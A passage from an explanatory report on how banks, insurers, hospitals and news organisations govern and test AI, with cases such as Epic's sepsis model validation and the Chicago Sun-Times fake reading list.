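| **AI systems from third parties** | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| **AI systems rated high-materiality** | – | 16% | 7% |
| **High-materiality systems from third parties** | – | 35% | 53% |

Firms class a system as high-materiality if they judge that its failure would greatly affect them or their customers. The number of these systems rose, but their share of all reported systems fell from 16% to 7%, so the total must have more than doubled. Firms consider most of the new systems fairly minor.

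Firms increasingly buy the AI systems that matter most to them, known as high-materiality systems. Third parties supplied 35% of these in 2024 and 53% in 2026. Their share of the remaining systems rose less, from about 33% (by implication) to about 38%.

They also understand the systems they buy much less well. 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party AI, and 81% relied instead on vendors' assurance and contracts. Wraight reports that the most common governance difficulty, selected by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management to vendors' models. A firm can test a model thoroughly on its own cases without deep knowledge of it, as the bank did with the fraud model. A vendor's audit report can't replace that test because it doesn't show how the product performs on the bank's own customers.

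Firms seem more likely to have written rules for AI than to check it after launch. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported testing for leakage or reviewing systems periodically. A firm that doesn't monitor a model it bought is unlikely to notice when the vendor changes it. Generative AI made up 56% of all the systems these firms reported, so American regulators' exclusion of it would also leave out much of what they use.

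Agents are common but have little freedom. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed them, and the same share used them to support human decisions. 46% let agents carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% used agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement as they acted. Among the more ambitious uses, 16% of firms used agents for customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to within the next year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

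The regulators cautioned that the survey's respondents and scope had changed, which limits comparisons with earlier years. They also presented the results as evidence only about the participating firms. The 2024 edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted AI "use cases", which may not correspond exactly to systems. Ten firms account for 43% of the systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of respondents reported ten systems or fewer. The percentages of systems are therefore weighted towards a few large institutions, whereas the percentages of firms count a small broker and a big bank equally.

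All the answers are self-reported to the firms' own regulators, and few firms would want to admit to having no AI policy. The finding that only 24% claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought is more believable, because that is unflattering to tell a regulator.

### What the FCA found

The FCA has long said it will not write AI-specific rules, and firms have struggled to work out how the existing rules apply. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, contacts with industry and testing programmes for firms (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)). A commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three areas of focus: customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and the ability to keep operating when something fails.

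Firms' controls had not kept up with their deployments. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The monitoring gaps fit the survey's finding that only about half of firms monitor their systems. Accountability can easily become unclear when a firm buys a product from a vendor. For example, if a lender's chatbot gives wrong advice to someone behind on a loan, the IT department may own the software, the collections team the script and the vendor the model, with nobody responsible for the answer.

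*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's account of a 2026 global survey, describes significant and unresolved friction between firms and vendors over who should answer for failures, although the regulatory standard is that the financial firm is accountable. A bank can ask its vendor to pay for losses, but it can't transfer its regulatory duties to the vendor.

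Lawyers expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warnings and mentions failings at more than 200 companies. Law firms gain clients from such warnings, which is a reason to trust the prediction somewhat less. But the published examples make it harder for a firm to claim it didn't know what the FCA wanted.

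On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms and for the technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products for the sector. Including these companies makes sense because an agent that moves a customer's savings might come from a technology company instead of a bank. But the FCA normally has much more power over the firms it authorises than over companies that only sell them software.

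### Insurers' duties

The same survey and FCA guidance cover British insurers, but the PRA wrote its 2023 model risk principles for banks. Insurers have traditionally checked mainly the models they use to calculate capital, which need the PRA's approval. That process doesn't cover a chatbot that handles claims. The FCA's Consumer Duty is more relevant there, since it requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

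In the United States, the states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had adopted it by 2025. It calls for insurers to have a written programme for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions, such as pricing and claims. The programme should include due diligence on vendors and, where appropriate, contract terms that let the insurer audit them. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, without creating new law.

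Colorado and New York have gone further. In 2021, Colorado barred insurers from using algorithms or outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate, and its regulator later required life insurers to keep an inventory of the algorithms and outside data they use. New York's regulator told insurers in 2024 that they can't rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product doesn't discriminate, or on the fact that the product is proprietary. If a vendor won't reveal enough for an insurer to check, the insurer has to find another way to test the product or stop using it.

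Insurers often have to test their pricing models for unlawful discrimination, which the fraud model's validators did not have to do. A pricing model can predict claims accurately and still discriminate, for instance by charging more in postcodes that correlate with race, so a back-test against past claims would not reveal the problem. The insurer has to compare prices between groups, but it often doesn't hold data on its customers' race and may have to estimate it from names and addresses. The EU's AI Act classes AI used to price life and health insurance or to score individuals' credit as high-risk.

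### Does supervision explain the caution?

Financial firms are cautious about how much AI may do on its own, but they adopt it readily. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 16% of all firms. Supervision is a more likely reason for the limits on autonomy than weak competition, since financial executives in the AICPA-CIMA survey were about as worried about their competitors' use of AI as executives elsewhere. Firms may also limit autonomy because they are afraid of losing their own money.

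Hedge funds offer a rough comparison with banks, because the guidance on banks' models does not apply to them. The hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, and neither do the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. A fund can quickly lose a lot of money if an agent trades badly, so it has a reason to be careful even without an examiner.

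The Census and Eurobarometer figures showed that companies outside finance also give AI little autonomy. Those surveys measured different things from the British one, but they don't suggest that finance is unusually cautious. The reasons financial firms give are also mostly practical. In the 2026 survey, the most common major constraint on buying AI was concern about information security and resilience (40%), followed by limited transparency (34%). Financial Institutions News notes that respondents to the regulators' 2022 survey saw no particular regulatory barriers to adopting AI responsibly, although that was before chatbots became common.

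Supervision probably explains much of how banks check their AI. Few other industries employ people whose job is to test a model they did not choose and, if necessary, object to its launch. Banks built up those teams under SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk. Supervision can also reduce the pressure to deploy early. If every bank has to validate its models, a careful bank is less likely to lose customers to one that skips the work. That effect depends on regulators being willing to criticise banks that skip validation, and the American agencies have now ruled out such criticism under their model guidance.

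Supervision matters most where someone other than the firm using the AI bears the loss. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 1,000 people who would have repaid. The lender loses £200 of profit on each, or £200,000 in total, and the applicants borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of £1,500 each, or £1.5 million. The error costs £1.7 million in total, but a lender that counted only its own losses would spend at most £200,000 on fixing the model unless a supervisor made it spend more.

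Self-interest seems a likelier reason than supervision for banks to keep AI from trading, because banks pay for their own bad trades. Supervision has more to add in lending and insurance. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs still kept AI from making trading decisions in November 2026, seven months after American regulators left agents out of their model guidance. This is weak evidence about the effect of supervision, because the banks had their own reason to be careful and seven months is a short time. It would be stronger evidence if American banks let agents approve or reject customers well before British banks did.

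## How hospitals choose and test AI

In 2025, 81% of American hospitals used AI, according to an analysis of a national survey (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). That is about three times the Census Bureau's rate for the whole health care sector, which includes many small practices. Hospitals have no equivalent of the bank examiner who asks to see a model's test results, and for now each hospital mostly decides for itself what to check. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write that it is unclear who in American health care should set the rules for AI, test it and pay when it goes wrong.

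### Who decides

Requests for AI products often come from a hospital department. For example, the head of emergency medicine might want a tool that warns of dangerous infections. IT staff then check whether the tool works with the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. Lawyers review privacy, an executive reviews the price, and in many hospitals a committee of clinicians and managers gives the final approval.

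*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as an infection or a missed appointment. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one group. Chang and colleagues compare this to the layers of checking in finance, but a bank's validators did not choose the model they test, whereas a hospital department head who asked for a product may also help to judge it. When several groups share the job, each may also assume that another has run the tests.

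The company that supplies a hospital's patient record software often has a lot of influence over which AI the hospital uses. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their record software supplier. That supplier's software already holds the patient data and can show results on the screen where doctors work. The hospital also may not need a new contract or security review. An outside vendor has to connect to the same data, sometimes with help from a record software supplier that sells a competing product.

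Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records, serves about half of American hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 49% of Epic's hospitals used generative AI built into the record system in 2024, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 14% of Meditech's. Epic's customers tend to be larger and richer, but when the study adjusted for such differences, they were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to use generative AI or plan to within a year.

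Hospitals rely less on the supplier of their patient record system for AI products that don't need the full record. Of hospitals that use AI to draft messages to patients, 77% rely only on that supplier. But 83% of those using chatbots that talk to patients, and 73% of those using AI to read scans, rely only on other sources. So a committee considering AI for draft messages or infection warnings may only be deciding whether to switch on a feature, without comparing it with a rival product.

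### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

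| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| **All stays** | 38,455 |
| **Stays with sepsis** | 2,552 |
| **Stays with an alert** | 6,971 |
| **Stays with sepsis and an alert** | 843 |
| **Stays with sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics** | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Staff responding to its alerts would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the cases it did catch, doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway. Only one alert in 38 pointed to a patient with sepsis who did not get timely treatment.

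Epic's information sheet listed an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

The gap came largely from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that doctors are already worried. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition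 that meant little to hospitals or patients.

Later work supports Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model was right 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It was right 62% of the time on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% of the time on those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

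Epic released a second version in 2022 that used an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic said it had started the redesign in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). If so, the study may have influenced the redesign but did not prompt it.

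The new version of the sepsis model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But if the alert were set to catch 60% of cases, staff would still have to check between four and eight patients for each real case.

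To catch that 60%, Michigan would need alerts at scores of 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need them at 37 or more. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would give advance warning of about 42% of all sepsis cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

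In August 2025, three years after the release, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second. The work of retraining the model may be one reason.

### Testing on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can find such problems by testing a system on the hospital's own data and cases, which is called local evaluation. Mass General Brigham, a large health system based in Boston, tested the second version of Epic's model at nine hospitals before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

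Local evaluation usually begins with a retrospective test, in which the hospital runs the model on old records and compares the scores with what happened. This is cheap and can't hurt anyone. The hospital has to exclude the records used to train the model, as Mass General Brigham did with about 250,000 visits from early 2023. It also has to discard scores from after doctors had acted, which Epic failed to do. Old records can still make a model look more accurate than it would be in live use, because they may include a diagnosis or reading that staff entered hours after the event.

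A silent run solves that problem. The model scores current patients, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Mass General Brigham did this for 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. With the alert threshold set to best balance missed cases against false alarms, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours in advance, and flagged 21% of all visits. It would have flagged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of whom would have sepsis. If a nurse spent five minutes checking each flagged patient, that would take 21 hours of staff time a day. A committee can consider that workload before launch, but could learn little about it from an accuracy score alone.

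The run has to be silent because alerts change what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the model can seem right even when the patient had no infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues faced this risk because their four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts and couldn't switch them off for a study. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live, so the distortion was probably small.

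Next, the hospital shows the alerts to staff in a few wards and compares their patients with those in similar wards without alerts, to see whether staff respond and whether patients get antibiotics sooner. For Epic's model, the emergency department would be a sensible place to start, since Dutta and colleagues found that the model separated patients with and without sepsis best there and worst in intensive care.

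A before-and-after comparison is easier but can mislead. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. The alerts prompt staff to look harder and record another 50 mild cases, and all of those patients recover. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, even though 20 patients still die. Comparing wards with and without the alert would help to reveal this, provided that the hospital counts deaths among all their patients and not just among recorded sepsis cases.

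After a wider launch, the hospital keeps monitoring the model, including how well it works for different groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no sign that the new version did notably worse for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity, after adjusting for how common sepsis was in each. At Mass General Brigham, the area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients within a group, was 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients. A hospital should also count the cases the model misses in each group at the alert level it uses, because one level may suit some groups better than others.

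Small hospitals would struggle to check whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients, even with expert staff. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. Either would need years of data to tell whether the model missed more cases among, say, Hispanic patients.

### What hospitals report

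The American Hospital Association asks hospitals about AI every year. Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of these hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the supplier of their electronic health record system, 61% had tested for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Federal researchers have since published figures for later years.

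| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictive AI built into the record system** | 66% | 71% | 57% |
| **Generative AI built into the record system** | – | 32% | 61% |
| **Any generative AI** | – | – | 77% |
| **Users testing most or all predictive models for accuracy** | 63% | 71% | – |
| **Users testing most or all predictive models for bias** | 44% | 57% | – |

Hospitals probably kept using predictive AI in 2025. That year's figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the survey changed its questions and the researchers counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, whereas the earlier figures left them out. In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, including tools outside the record system. Richwine and colleagues also say that generative AI use more than doubled in a year, but the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the record system. Counting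 only those tools in both years, use nearly doubled, from 32% to 61%.

Testing became more common between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals that used models in 2024, 82% tested at least some of them for accuracy, 74% tested at least some for bias, and 79% monitored at least some after launch. Very few said they did no testing, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy and 21% didn't know about bias. The survey behind these figures goes to whoever knows most about a hospital's technology, so if that person doesn't know, doctors using the model are unlikely to know either.

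These figures probably overstate how carefully hospitals test AI. They are self-reported, only about half of hospitals responded, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from a six-month silent trial to a review of 50 charts. The published testing figures also cover only predictive models, although more hospitals now use generative AI.

Everson and colleagues looked at whether careful hospitals were slower to adopt generative AI. Of the hospitals that consistently tested their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that consistently did just one of the three, 61% already used it, as did 28% of those that consistently did none. Hospitals that test thoroughly may be more cautious about new products, though the survey can't show why they waited.

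Richer hospitals have more AI and test it more. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. In 2025, after adjusting for other differences, hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI and 11 points more likely to use generative AI. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 6 points less likely to use either kind. The gap may be closing for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. They still lagged in predictive AI, but their use of generative AI was not significantly lower after adjustment for other factors.

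Wider access to AI adds risk if hospitals don't test what they buy. A poor hospital without a sepsis model misses any benefit but also avoids the model's errors. If it buys the model but can't test it, the alert level may suit another hospital's patients rather than its own. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals skip testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the harm and a belief that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

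### Why AI note-taking spread so fast

Note-taking is now the most common use of AI in American hospitals. A tool records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used such a tool.

The main attraction of AI note-taking tools is relief from paperwork, which many doctors finish at home in the evening and which contributes to burnout. Time savings have been modest in trials. At UCLA, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two note-taking products or to neither. Doctors given Nabla spent about 10% less time on notes than the control group, while those given Microsoft's product showed no significant saving. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits and reported occasional clinically significant errors in the notes. In a smaller randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin,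 Afshar and colleagues found that a note-taking tool reduced burnout scores.

A hospital may want an AI note-taking tool even if it saves little time. Doctors who like the tool may prefer to work where they can have it, and replacing a doctor who leaves is expensive. Competition for doctors, as well as for patients, therefore puts pressure on hospitals to adopt it. Doctors ask for the tool themselves, which may also help explain why AI note-taking spread to so many hospitals so quickly.

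Hospitals also adopt AI to help with billing. Insurers pay according to codes that the clinical note has to justify, so a fuller note can support a higher payment. In 2025, 45% of hospitals used generative AI to suggest billing codes from the chart, and 30% used it to draft requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, the fastest growth of any use.

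Insurers also use software to review and reject claims, which gives hospitals a reason to keep using their own. If a hospital's software raises the payments it receives by 2% and the insurer's software then cuts them by 2%, both have paid for software and neither is better off. But if only the hospital stops, it loses the 2%, so it faces the same dilemma as the firms in the two-firm game.

A hospital committee may approve AI note-taking with little testing because it seems less dangerous than AI diagnosis. But errors in notes can affect later treatment, and doctors may skim the drafts. A hospital can check for errors by having clinicians compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits.

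Such a test would not reveal whether patients had agreed to be recorded. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had recorded visits through a note-taking tool without proper consent. He also alleges that his visit note falsely said he had consented. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. A hospital could reduce this risk by having staff write down the patient's answer before the tool starts, instead of letting the software insert a standard sentence about consent.

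### Guidance and disclosure

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI and keep the board informed. It says that before buying a product, hospitals should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will test or adjust it on a sample resembling their own patients. After launch, they should give tools that affect clinical decisions more frequent checks than administrative tools, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation.

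The advice on consent is vaguer. Hospitals should tell patients about AI "when appropriate" and obtain consent where relevant. Palmieri and colleagues point out that this leaves hospitals to decide the hard questions, such as whether every radiology report needs a disclaimer.

Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. In 2026 the Commission added a voluntary certification that covers how a hospital governs, monitors and explains its AI, but doesn't certify any product (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Hospitals that already test AI well are probably the most likely to apply. Compulsory standards would cover the others, but some small hospitals could not meet them. Courts may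 look to the guidance when they decide whether a hospital was negligent.

Palmieri and colleagues question why thousands of hospitals should each test the same AI products. Hospitals can rely on state licences instead of testing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI in the same way. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet products. The Biden administration supported the idea, and the Trump administration opposed it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would favour the dominant vendors.

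Epic's sepsis model suggests how a central laboratory and individual hospitals could divide the work of testing AI. A laboratory could have noticed that Epic dated the onset of sepsis from the doctor's response, and could have pooled enough patients to check the model's performance in small groups. It could not have told Michigan to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory to set its own at 37, so each hospital would still need a silent run, though a much simpler one.

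Federal rules have focused on disclosure. Since 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record software have had to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data, intended use and test results. The health department proposed removing these requirements in December 2025 and was taking public comments in early 2026. Without the requirements, a hospital would have to get the same information through its contract, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a rural hospital with one supplier.

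Disclosure helps most when a hospital has someone who can interpret it. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model gave an accuracy figure that was correct under Epic's definition. A hospital could learn little from that figure unless it knew how Epic had dated the onset of sepsis and understood why that mattered.

### Utah's staged release

Utah is trying a more gradual way to give AI responsibility. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already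 let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

The early stages can catch common errors but not rare ones. After 100 prescriptions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%, by the same arithmetic as for the bank's samples of summaries. Such rates may be acceptable for acne cream, where most mistakes do little damage, but not for blood thinners, where even 0.6% would mean six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions.

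A hospital could release a note-taking tool or a sepsis alert in the same way, with larger numbers for riskier uses. It should base each step on both the number of patients treated and the errors found so far, and return to the previous stage whenever the vendor changes the model.

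## How news and entertainment companies decide to use AI

When an AI model writes a newspaper article, a reader may be the first person to look at it closely, whereas a doctor can read a model's summary of a patient's chart before it affects the patient. No agency approves or inspects the AI tools that newspapers use. In the United States, the First Amendment would make such an agency very hard to create. IPSO, which regulates most British newspapers, handles complaints about articles they have already published. Publishers therefore write their own rules, and many are doing so while their income falls.

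### Cheaper stories

News websites need visitors to sell advertising or subscriptions, and many of those visitors used to come from search engines. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) describes news executives watching that traffic disappear as readers turn to chatbots. They can use AI to publish as much as before with fewer people. According to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026), by October 2026 one reporter using AI was producing most of the business site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day, which leaves less than ten minutes per story in an eight-hour day.

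Suppose a story earns a website $20 in advertising and a reporter costs $300 a day. A reporter who writes three stories a day loses the site $240. If the same reporter publishes 50 with AI, the site makes $700. Suppose one of the 50 contains a serious error, which costs the site $200 in lost readers. A fact-checker who would catch it also costs $300 a day, so the site makes more money without one. The person the story misdescribes might lose far more than $200, but the site can ignore that loss unless the person sues.

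UK journalists were already using AI widely in 2024. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* draws on a survey of 1,004 journalists from August to November that year. The University of Oxford's *Most UK journalists perceive AI as a threat, new RISJ research reveals* reports that 56% of them used AI for work at least once a week and 62% saw it as a threat. Ponsford's (2025) *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* adds that 83% were strongly concerned about AI's effect on public trust in journalism. Models have improved a great deal since the survey, so current use is probably higher.

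Much of what journalists use AI for, such as transcribing interviews or searching documents, never reaches readers directly, and Tani found that most large news organisations kept AI to this kind of work. But some AI-written text does reach print. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection software flagged roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers as at least partly AI-written, with higher rates at small local papers. Detectors make mistakes, so the 9% is only an estimate.

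### Rules, review, disclosure and corrections

A newsroom's first safeguard is a set of rules on how staff may use AI. A typical policy might allow transcription and headline suggestions but forbid AI-written quotations. According to Tani, the New York Times also warns staff in internal documents about copyright infringement (a risk that some vendors agree by contract to cover) and exposing confidential sources. Many newsrooms have no policy. When the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed more than 200 journalists in developing and emerging economies for a 2025 report, over 80% used AI but only 13% said their employer had an official policy. The sample was small and not random, so the figures may be quite different in other countries.

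Rules on AI use are hard to enforce because an editor usually can't tell from a draft whether the writer used AI. Editors are supposed to catch the errors anyway, but they mostly read for clarity, structure and tone, and an invented quotation can be good on all three. Rosenbaum (2026) says in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 faulty quotations in it. To catch them, someone would have had to compare each quotation with its source. At five minutes per quotation, checking a book with 300 of them would take 25 hours.

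Even experienced journalists make mistakes with AI. Columbia Journalism Review describes how Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, used quotations that AI had distorted. Errors can also occur when AI is used for narrow tasks. The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, and an error got through despite guardrails (Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

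Publishers can also tell readers that AI wrote a text, but few seem to. Russell and colleagues read 100 of the articles their software had flagged and found a disclosure in only five. If readers trust labelled articles less, publishers have a reason not to label them. The EU's AI Act requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A careful review probably helps readers more than a label would, but a publisher might also count a quick skim as a review.

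The last check is the correction, which comes after people have read the error and only if somebody notices it. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list in *AI in journalism* of AI mishaps at publications from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times. The list can't show how often AI causes errors, because it leaves out errors nobody caught and doesn't count articles without errors.

### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

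On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published "Heat Index", a 64-page summer guide. It recommended 15 books, but more than half of them did not exist, including the first, *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by the novelist Isabel Allende. A freelance writer, not the newspaper's staff, had used AI to make the list, and the content distributor King Features, part of the media company Hearst, had sold the finished guide to the newspaper, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the guide too.

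King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. The policy failed because the writer of the book list didn't disclose that he had used AI. He also admitted that he hadn't checked its output (Fortune, 2025).

Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Chicago Sun-Times, looked at the guide, and the company had historically not reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Its spokesman said this was "mainly because it's coming from a newspaper publisher" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The newspaper relied on King Features, which relied on the freelancer. Looking up the guide's 15 book titles in a library catalogue would have taken about 15 minutes.

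Two months earlier, the Sun-Times had announced that 20% of its staff had accepted buyouts (Connecticut Public, 2025). The newspaper had skipped this review even when it had more staff, so the cuts alone do not explain the error. They may have contributed if they made the newspaper more dependent on outside material.

The Sun-Times also did not tell readers that the section came from outside the newspaper, which Melissa Bell, the chief executive of its owner, called unacceptable (Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*). Readers, not editors, discovered the fake books. The newspaper then replaced the section in its electronic edition with a letter from Bell and did not charge subscribers for that day's paper. eWeek reports that The Atlantic found invented quotations and experts elsewhere in the guide, so correcting the book list would not have been enough. King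 Features ended its relationship with the writer.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn its articles into an audio programme for each listener. Before the launch, testers read sample scripts and marked each as a pass or a fail, with newsroom testers judging whether it was publishable. Between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in each of three rounds. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended launching the tool, with a label saying that it was unfinished and could make errors.

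These failure rates probably overstate the number of serious errors, because the testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. Even so, if the launch version was no better than the best test round, a daily listener would hear about five scripts a week that the testers would have failed.

*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found invented and misattributed quotations within two days of the podcasts' launch. The podcasts also sometimes presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. The head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wanted the Post to withdraw the tool immediately. The newsroom's union also objected. But the company defended the podcast as a beta still in testing and promised to keep improving it.

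Personalisation also makes the usual checks impractical. An editor can read an article before it is published, but can't read 100,000 different scripts. Corrections are harder too, because the Post would have to work out which listeners heard each mistake. The app instead told listeners to "verify information" against the original articles (OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025)). Few people listening on the way to work will do that, and having to read the articles removes much of the reason to use the podcast.

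The Post had not set a rule before the tests about what result would stop the launch, so the product team could treat a 68% failure rate as something to fix later. Competition may have added to the pressure. Yahoo released almost the same product that week, and the Post had been losing subscribers.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

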